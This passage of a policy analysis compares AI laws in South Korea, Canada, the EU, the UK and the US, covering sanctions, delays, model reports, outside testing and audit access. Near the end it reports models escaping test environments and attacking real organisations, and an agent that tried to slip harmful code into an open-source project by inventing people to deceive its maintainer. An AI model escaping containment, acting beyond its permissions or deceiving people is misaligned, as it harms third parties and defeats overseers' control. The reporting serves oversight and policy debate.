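| Missing safeguards for a high-impact system (Article 34) | Corrective order |
| No impact assessment (Article 35) | No separate sanction |
| No representative in Korea, for foreign companies that need one (Article 36) | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Ignoring a corrective order | Fine |

A fine of 30 million won is roughly US$20,000. For a large company, the maximum fine for most breaches of the EU's rules for providers and deployers is at least €15 million, hundreds of times higher. A 30 million won fine would be negligible for a big Korean bank, so an order to fix a system, and the resulting publicity, would probably matter more to it.

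The rule on representatives applies to foreign companies above certain sizes, such as those averaging more than a million daily users in Korea over three months. It also applies to foreign companies that have already paid a fine for ignoring a corrective order. ITIF objects to the size thresholds and wants stricter oversight only for high-impact systems, whether their makers are Korean or foreign. That approach would fit the Act's aim better, though regulators would still need someone in the country to contact.

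For now, companies are unlikely to face even these sanctions. The ministry announced that it would hold off on investigations, corrective orders and fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026. It will still investigate in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

South Korea has suspended only the sanctions, whereas the EU postponed the duties themselves. A company that launched a hiring tool in South Korea in March 2026 still had to review it before launch and, if the tool was high-impact, run a risk plan and name a supervisor. A company that ignores the law during the suspension is still breaking it, and someone who sues the company might use the breach as evidence. In the short term, though, the two approaches probably have much the same effect on a company that cares only about penalties.

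The exception for violations of human rights could in theory cover the benefit model. If the model wrongly refused hundreds of people with psychiatric conditions, the ministry would have good reason to investigate early. But it would first need to hear about the refusals, and claimants who were never notified of the model are unlikely to report them.

### The first year

Because sanctions are on hold, the questions companies asked are the best evidence from the first year. The ministry opened a support desk to explain the law, and it had received 461 online consultations by September, according to Cho Byeo-ri's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026).

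| Subject | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties under Article 31 | 212 | 46% |
| Whether a system is high-impact | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

Many of the transparency questions were about how to label AI-generated content. The 117 questions about high-impact status are more relevant here because they show that companies were still unsure about the law's scope eight months after it took effect, and that some were taking the review seriously. The figures count questions rather than companies, so they may include several from one cautious company and leave out companies that never considered the law.

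The desk gives free advice, but only the ministry's formal confirmation determines whether a system is high-impact. It is unclear how many confirmations the ministry has issued. Publishing anonymised decisions would be more useful than publishing the total, because if the ministry had ruled on one bank's credit model, other banks could learn from its reasoning.

Staffing may be part of the problem. The National Information Society Agency, which supports the ministry's work on high-impact AI, had eight employees working on the subject in October 2026, all of whom also had other duties, according to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026). The agency's plan put the work at about 30%. If that is the share of each person's time, the eight amount to fewer than three full-time staff, who would have to advise companies, support impact assessments and prepare inspections for the whole country.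 When the lawmaker Kim Sun-min raised the figures in parliament, the agency's president said it would consider hiring more people.

### What the government, business and civil society want

The government argues for a light law on the grounds that Korea needs to build an AI industry before regulating it heavily. In September 2025 it called its approach "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The suspension of fines also has a practical defence. The ministry was still issuing guidelines on the day companies had to start complying, and it would have been unfair to fine a company for misreading a rule that even specialists found unclear.

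Industry wants more clarity and, in some cases, fewer duties. CCIA (2025), a US technology trade group, raised "serious concerns" about the draft decree, including its process for deciding which systems are high-impact and its requirements for impact assessments. Judging by the support desk's figures, the concern about the process seems justified. The complaint about assessments is less convincing, because a company can skip one without being fined.

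Civil society groups think the law does too little. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, sums up the argument over the draft decree in two phrases, "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". A report by the digital rights group Jinbonet (APC, 2025) describes the spread of AI systems through policing, schools and welfare, and warns about bias, opacity and surveillance. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the September 2025 draft made regulation largely symbolic by delaying the consequences of a breach and narrowing the law's reach.

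The critics are right about the impact assessment, which depends almost entirely on public buyers for its force. Their criticism is less convincing if it is aimed at the whole Act, because the pre-launch review and the Article 34 safeguards are binding. These duties apply to private lenders, employers and hospitals that Canada's Directive does not cover, provided that these organisations count as operators. Their value will become clearer once the ministry starts to enforce them.

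Lawmakers received nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). One would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list, which would answer part of Kang's question about personnel decisions. Another would require public bodies to conduct security reviews before using AI. These reviews could prevent a leak of claimants' medical records but would not reveal biased scores.

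A separate bill from September would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI decisions in public services (Kim Mi-jung, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*). This comes closer to what the claimant needs, because she could ask why she scored 34 whether or not the agency counts as an operator.

In November the presidential AI strategy council decided that ministries should try amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and that rules for companies should clarify current standards instead of adding duties. It made an exception for cases where AI misuse endangers lives or basic rights and existing law cannot address the problem. The council had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years (Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*).

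The ministry has worked on its own reform through a study group of about 50 people, with separate panels for academics, industry and civil society. Since September a smaller team has been turning the discussions into draft articles, and an official said the team might prepare more than one version of an article where the panels disagreed sharply. By early December the group had a draft that would make the Act's terms consistent and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum, according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥*. A clear definition of "provide" would determine whether the bank has to tell its loan applicants about the model.

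## Canada drops its AI bill and the EU postpones its high-risk rules, 2025 to 2026

While South Korea was bringing its AI law into force, Canada's AI bill failed and the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and the privacy bill that followed in June 2026 contains no general duty to assess AI systems. The EU kept most of its rules but moved their start to December 2027 and August 2028. As of December 2026, neither Canadian federal law nor the EU AI Act yet required private companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them.

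### What Canada's AI bill would have required

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, known as AIDA, was the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments, and AIDA would have added duties for private companies. A company would first have worked out whether its system was high-impact. If so, it would have had to:

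- take steps to reduce the risk of harm and "biased output", and check whether they worked
- keep records of those steps and of its reasoning
- describe the system on a public website in plain language, including its purpose, the kinds of decisions or predictions it makes, and the safeguards
- tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to

In DWW (2023), a law firm's copy of the bill that includes later proposed amendments, "biased output" covers unjustified adverse treatment on any ground in the Canadian Human Rights Act. Disability is one of those grounds, and in 1996 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that an employer's insurance plan discriminated by giving people with mental disabilities less than people with physical ones. The benefit model's higher error rate for psychiatric claims could therefore have counted as biased output, which the model's vendor would have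 had to try to reduce. AIDA exempted federal institutions, so the agency using the model would have been subject only to the Directive.

Under AIDA, the minister could have ordered a company to hand over records. With reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the minister could also have ordered the company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense, and then to fix any problems found. AIDA would not have required an audit of a company that was not under suspicion, whereas New York employers and large EU platforms need one every year.

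The maximum fine for breaching the main duties would have been C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, it would have risen to C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

### Why the bill failed

MPs approved Bill C-27 in principle on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). They did not yet know which systems AIDA would cover, because the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations that officials would write later.

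That September the minister told the parliamentary committee studying the bill that he was considering changes. The committee asked for the wording, and the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the AIDA amendments in late November, 17 months after introducing the bill. The amendments listed seven areas of high-impact use, including hiring, access to services, biometrics, healthcare and policing.

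Civil society groups thought the bill was too weak and the government had consulted too few people before writing it. The *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* from OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, proposed fixes for the "most glaring shortcomings" if the committee insisted on going ahead. It asked for continuing consultation, stronger protection of human rights and independent enforcement. Under the bill, the minister responsible for helping the AI industry grow would also have policed it.

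Businesses objected to the cost and to the uncertainty of facing large fines, and in some cases criminal charges, under a law whose main term had no settled meaning. The amendments addressed part of that complaint but prompted another, because the seven areas also included systems that moderate and recommend content on online platforms.

The two sides wanted different laws, but both had reason to dislike voting on a framework before knowing its contents. The committee had not finished its work by 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and the Governor General, on his advice, ended the parliamentary session. Unpassed bills lapse when a session ends, so AIDA lapsed with the rest of C-27.

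### Bill C-36 and automated decisions

Mark Carney's government did not bring AIDA back. On 15 June 2026 it introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the federal privacy law for private companies. This is the third attempt in six years to replace that law, after bills introduced in 2020 and 2022 lapsed (Gratton, *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the bill contains no equivalent of AIDA.

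Under the bill, a company would have to describe its automated systems in general terms in its privacy policy. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the company would also have to explain a system's prediction, recommendation or decision to the person concerned if the effects could be significant. The duty covers recommendations, so a company could not avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision.

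This would not help the woman whose disability claim scored 34, because her claim is with a federal agency and C-36 covers private organisations. If a private disability insurer bought the same model, a claimant whom the insurer turned down could ask why, and might learn which medical evidence counted against her. She would not learn that the model makes four times as many errors on psychiatric claims, and the insurer would have no duty under these provisions to find out.

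Whether the bill requires a privacy impact assessment depends on the company's legal reason for using the data. A company would normally need consent, but under section 18(3) it could instead rely on a "legitimate interest" if it first carried out an assessment, according to the law firm Blaney McMurtry (2026). Miller Thomson, another firm, lists further conditions. A reasonable person would have to expect the use, and its purpose could not be to influence that person's behaviour or decisions. The company would also have to reduce the risks it found, document its reasoning and describe the activity in its privacy policy.

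An insurer that obtained consent on its application form would not need this assessment, however risky its model was. Article 35 of the GDPR, by contrast, requires an assessment when a high risk is likely, even if people have consented. Bill C-36 also calls for a risk assessment before personal information leaves Canada, according to the law firm Hicks Morley (2026), but that assessment concerns where the data go and would not reveal a biased score.

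| Question | AIDA (lapsed) | Bill C-36 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| When must a company assess risks? | When its AI system is high-impact | When it relies on a legitimate interest or sends data abroad |
| What must it publish? | A description of each high-impact system | A general account of its automated systems |
| Can a person ask for an explanation? | Not under AIDA, though another part of C-27 provided for it | Yes, if the effects could be significant |
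| Who could start an audit? | The minister, on suspicion of a breach | A new commission |
| What is the highest fine? | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | The same |

### Who would enforce Bill C-36, and when

A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce the law. One of its members, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints, and companies or complainants could ask the full Commission to review the result. The Commission could issue binding orders, impose penalties and conduct audits. Gowling WLG, a law firm, says the maximum penalty is C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and the higher maximum in the table applies only to certain offences.

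The Commission does not exist yet, so the new privacy regime depends on a second bill. Bill C-34 would create the Commission as an online safety regulator, and C-36 would rename it and add privacy to its work, according to the law firm Fasken (2026).

The Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government, oversees both companies and federal bodies. Under C-36 the Commissioner would oversee only federal bodies, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data to charge you*. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) objects that cabinet would appoint the new Commission and that it would report to the AI minister, who is also trying to attract investment. The group made a similar complaint about AIDA. The Commission would at least be separate from the minister's department, and it could fine companies, which the Privacy Commissioner cannot do. But Parliament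 could have given the existing Commissioner that power, and the case for moving enforcement is weaker than the case for stronger penalties.

Companies have plenty of time to prepare, since law professor Michael Geist estimates that the law would take effect in about 2030, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026). In late August 2026, the bill was awaiting its second-reading debate, according to the legislative record for *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). In September, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the bill's fate would depend on the autumn session.

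### Quebec's rules

Quebec already has such rules. Since September 2023, companies and provincial public bodies there have had to tell people when a decision about them is based only on automated processing of personal information. On request, they must explain the main factors behind the decision and which information they used. They must also let the person present her case to an employee who can review the decision.

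The word "only" makes these rules narrower than C-36. A provincial welfare agency in Quebec that used the benefit model could argue that the rules did not apply if a caseworker signed each refusal.

Quebec's duty to assess projects in advance is broader. A company or public body must carry out a privacy impact assessment before it buys, builds or overhauls an information system that handles personal information. Consent does not remove the duty, so the private insurer would need an assessment in Quebec even where C-36 would not require one. The province's privacy regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover on companies, and courts can impose higher fines. But as under the GDPR, organisations do not have to publish these assessments, so outsiders may never see them.

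### Why the EU was not ready

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the harmonised standards that would spell out these duties were late. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards organisations missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a new one in August 2025.

Governments were also late in designating the authorities that would enforce the Act, which they were supposed to do by August 2025. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, missing standards and guidance, slow progress in setting up national authorities, and delays in arranging for outside bodies to check systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

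The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would have begun by fixed final dates.

Parliament and the Council kept the final dates and dropped the flexible part. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and approved a compromise with the Council on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). National governments approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

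| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | No change |

Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, and they prevent the Commission from deciding by itself when the law begins. But they also mean the duties will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either apply the rules without them or postpone a second time.

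### Which cuts lawmakers rejected

The Commission had also proposed to cut some duties permanently. Most importantly, providers that exempt their own systems under Article 6(3) would no longer have to register them in the EU database. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, partly because a provider could then claim the exemption without the public finding out.

Lawmakers kept the registration duty, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. A provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available.

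A second proposal would have ended companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and left governments to encourage training. The final text keeps a weaker duty. Companies must "support the development" of staff knowledge but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course on automation bias might be enough for the welfare agency to comply, even if caseworkers continued to follow the score.

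The Commission also wanted to make it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias, which the AI Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do. Lawmakers agreed to extend this permission to more organisations, including deployers, but insisted that the use be "strictly necessary". The welfare agency could now use claimants' medical information to compare the model's error rates for psychiatric and physical claims. It would have to show that other data would not work, restrict access to the medical information and delete it afterwards.

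This could be the most useful change in the package for disability claimants. The agency holds the closed files and appeal results, so it may be better placed than the vendor to measure the gap. But the article expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, so an agency can choose not to examine the data.

The amendments barely change the central requirements on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Since 2 December 2026, they have also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

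### Changes for products and smaller companies

Product makers got more relief. Lawmakers moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's list that already includes cars and aircraft, so the machinery law will contain its own AI requirements, which the Commission must write so that they apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where other product laws already give at least equal protection, so that the AI Act's overlapping duties can be relaxed.

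The narrower definition of a safety component also excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. This is a reasonable clarification for a lift that learns when people usually leave the office, but the exclusion depends on manufacturers correctly predicting what happens when the software fails.

Small and medium-sized companies can now use a shorter form for their technical documentation, as can "small mid-caps", a new category for companies that are too large to count as medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Outside assessors must accept the shorter form. Some small companies can also run a simpler quality management system.

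The shorter form could save the benefit model's vendor a lot of work, but it could harm claimants if the Commission's version no longer requires accuracy figures by group. If the form has only one box for accuracy, the vendor will probably enter the overall error rate of 6.5%.

Small mid-caps also face lower fines. For most breaches, the limit is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, instead of the higher. A vendor with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million would now pay at most €3 million for skipping the conformity assessment, down from €15 million.

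### Who supervises AI systems after the amendments

National authorities were going to supervise most high-risk systems. The amendments make the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising two kinds of system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is AI in the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

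If a company built a benefit-scoring system on a large language model it had trained itself, the AI Office would supervise that company. A national authority would still supervise the welfare agency using the system, because the agency is a separate organisation. A claimant harmed by a poor model combined with a rushed caseworker might need both authorities to investigate. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the same division of responsibility in its guidance on the new law.

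The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. It must publish its decisions. For AI in a very large platform or search engine, the preamble directs the AI Office to start with the company's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. Auditors of those platforms have often declined to judge compliance with duties that the Commission was investigating, so the AI Office may find little in the audits on the hardest questions.

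One change addresses a long-standing weakness of independent audits, which is that providers choose their own auditors. When a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside check before sale, the Commission will appoint the notified body to act on its behalf, and the provider will pay. The change will affect few systems, because biometrics is the only listed use with a compulsory outside check and national authorities will still supervise most products. It would still be a useful trial of an idea that neither New York nor the Digital Services Act has adopted.

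The amendments also clarify that equality bodies and other rights regulators can ask the market surveillance authority for any document the Act requires a company to keep, and that the authority must obtain it from the company if necessary. An equality body investigating the benefit model could therefore get the vendor's test results without relying on the vendor's goodwill. But it would have to wait until the vendor's duties apply, and it would depend on the market surveillance authority to pass the documents on promptly.

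### How ready the EU was in late 2026

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had listed it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Vendors now have a recognised standard for deciding who approves a model and how staff handle complaints. They still lack recognised standards for model accuracy and data quality, which are the ones that could make them measure psychiatric errors.

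How experts write the standards is also in dispute. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The request matters because standards committees will settle questions that affect claimants and job applicants, who are rarely represented on them.

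The Commission also has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product safety laws. Its guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which could leave vendors that wait for it only three months to act before the duties begin for listed uses.

To avoid a shortage of assessors, the amendments let notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them. These bodies must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. Product laws often don't cover biometric systems, so the assessors of those systems need designation under the AI Act itself. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need one of these assessors, and a shortage could keep even careful companies off the market.

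The EU-level bodies were further along. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, elected its co-chairs on 16 November and that the AI Office briefed it on enforcement. But national authorities will do most of the work on benefits, hiring and credit, and delays in setting them up were one of the official reasons for the postponement.

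### Was the delay justified?

Supporters of the delay argue that companies should not face fines under rules that nobody can yet test against. A vendor that designed its own bias test in 2026 might have had to repeat the work when the standard came out. Small vendors would have found this hardest, because they cannot afford to do the work twice. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). They still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot from August 2026.

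This argument is strong for technical details but weaker for basic checks. Following a standard is optional, and the Act's text has been public since 2024. The benefit model's vendor can count errors separately for psychiatric and physical claims without waiting for a European standard. Lawmakers could have started the simplest duties on time, such as telling people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, and postponed only those that depend on standards. South Korea instead kept the duties and suspended the fines.

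The main objection is that AI systems are already making or influencing decisions about people. Data protection law still applies to these systems, but it does not require anyone to test a model's accuracy separately for each group. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the AI Act.

The exemption for older systems makes the delay longer than it looks. Systems already on the market before the new start date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, and under the amendments this exemption covers the whole "type and model". If a company sells one copy of a CV-ranking tool on 1 December 2027, it can sell the tool with the same design to hundreds of other employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment.

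Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the vendor launched the benefit model on 2 September 2026, the original timetable would have required it to comply before launch. With the 16-month postponement, it has until August 2030, 47 months after launch. If 10,000 eligible people apply each year, the model would wrongly mark down about 2,500 of them over those 47 months. Compliance would not have prevented all of these errors, but the vendor would have had to document the model's accuracy for each group before anyone used it.

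Software changes often, so many private systems may lose their exemption within a few years. That depends on what counts as a significant change, and yearly retraining may not qualify. The rule also gives companies a reason not to fix exempt systems. A vendor that redesigns an exempt hiring tool to remove a bias could become subject to the full Act, while a competitor that leaves its biased tool unchanged stays exempt.

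So little was ready by the summer of 2026 that a delay was probably unavoidable, but lawmakers did not have to exempt older private systems indefinitely. They had already set a final date for public authorities, and applying the same date to employers and banks would have given them more than two and a half years after the new start date to make their older systems comply.

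## Reports and outside testing for the most capable models, 2025 to 2026

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept its rules for general-purpose AI models on schedule. The general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. Developers of the most capable models must test them and report serious incidents, regardless of how customers use the models. South Korea has a similar but lighter requirement. The UK, Canada and the US rely on agreements with companies.

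### Why rules tied to a use miss general models

The benefit model does one job, so its vendor can check whether that job is on the EU's list of high-risk uses. A large language model can summarise a medical file, write a cover letter or find a flaw in a bank's software, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for.

If the vendor builds its next scoring system on such a model, the high-risk rules require the vendor to test the scoring system but don't require the developer to test the underlying model. If that model misreads psychiatric reports, every product built on it could have the same fault. Other dangers fall outside the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits. A criminal could plan a cyberattack with a chatbot, and a model that breaks out of a test environment can do damage before anyone buys it.

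The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT's release, and chose computing power as the main trigger. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (piece of text) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so the EU's strictest duties for models would apply.

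This figure is a practical trigger because a company can calculate it before release, but it measures effort, not danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to contest it.

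### The model report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how developers can meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

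Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. They are unlikely to look much at problems such as a biased benefit score, so a vendor that builds on a general model still has to measure its own system's errors.

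Before release, a signatory writes a model report for the Commission's AI Office. The report covers:

- how the company built the model and expects people to use it
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations
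- any available reports from outside evaluators

The random samples are a good idea, because a company cannot pick only flattering examples and the AI Office can ask for more. But the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and promises not to release a model that exceeds it, much as the benefit model's vendor would choose its own maximum error rate under Article 9.

The AI Office must normally have the report by the time the model goes on sale. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to launch, but it must update the report when something important changes, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

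### Outside evaluators and public summaries

The Code also requires testing by qualified evaluators who are independent of the company, including financially. They should get enough information, computing power and time, with 20 business days given as appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version can reveal abilities that safeguards hide, such as explaining how to make a weapon.

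A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, judged partly by benchmark scores. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a company might also find nobody because it set unattractive terms.

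After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. No comparable group of outsiders has a right to test the systems that score job candidates in New York or benefit claimants in the EU.

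The public receives much less information than the AI Office does. Companies publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. A reader could learn that a company tested its model for cyberattack risks and considered the result acceptable, but not how close the model came to the limit.

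Companies must also report serious incidents, and the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline after the company learns of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

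### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies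 monitor the use of their models.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it has only sent requests to the companies and is assessing their replies.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October, lawyers doubted that the Commission could act on the two incidents, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

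The texts give some support to each side. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models attacked real organisations. But neither company had planned a test on those organisations, so a court might treat the attacks as accidents during an exempt activity. The Code commits signatories to managing risks during development as well as after release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law it explains. Whether the models were already on sale could also matter, since the exclusion covers work done before that point.

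If the companies' reading is right, the Act has a serious gap. A developer may run its most capable model internally for months before selling it, and on this reading a break-in during those months would fall outside the duties written for such models. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the law covers models that escape from testing.

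### South Korea, the UK, Canada and the US

South Korea also uses a computing threshold. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act and the enforcement decree cover systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, so the model with 300 billion parameters would be covered in the EU but not in South Korea. Operators of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and file the results with the Ministry of Science and ICT. They do not have to hire an outside evaluator or publish what they file. According to CSET, the Act also establishes an AI safety research institute, which could give the ministry some of its own expertise.

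Britain has no such law, but its AI Security Institute, a government research body, has had some of the best access of any outsider. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, as well as non-public versions and internal security information. Ticong (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the researchers' findings led to changes in Anthropic's safeguards.

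A company can also end this access when it likes. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. However, the institute did test a pre-release version of the next Mythos model, which was released in November.

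It isn't clear why Anthropic refused. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which the institute was allowed to test. The institute had also just had an accident while testing cyber skills. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Ticong. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, inventing people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

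Canada relies on a voluntary code from September 2023 for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. Developers who sign it agree to third-party audits of systems meant for public use before releasing them, but nobody can fine them if they don't comply. Canada also set up an AI safety institute in November 2024.

The US government has recently obtained a similar promise from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

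| | What triggers the check | What the government receives | Outside testing | If the company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Usually 10^25 operations | A model report and incident reports | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Fines, restrictions or a recall |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations | The results of the company's risk work | Not required | A corrective order, then a fine; on hold until at least January 2027 |
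| UK | The company's agreement | Whatever the company shares | By a government institute | No penalty |
| Canada | The company's signature | No regular filing | Promised for public systems | No penalty |
| US | The company's agreement | Details depend on the accord | Promised by six companies | No legal penalty |

### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its parameters and the calculations behind each answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers company records, such as training data, internal test results and release plans.

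An auditor can settle some issues just by querying a model. For example, an auditor could find the benefit model's fourfold gap by running it on closed files, without seeing its code. Queries are much weaker evidence that something never happens. If 1,000 varied questions produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day would give about 30,000 harmful answers daily, even if the auditor's questions are typical of real use.

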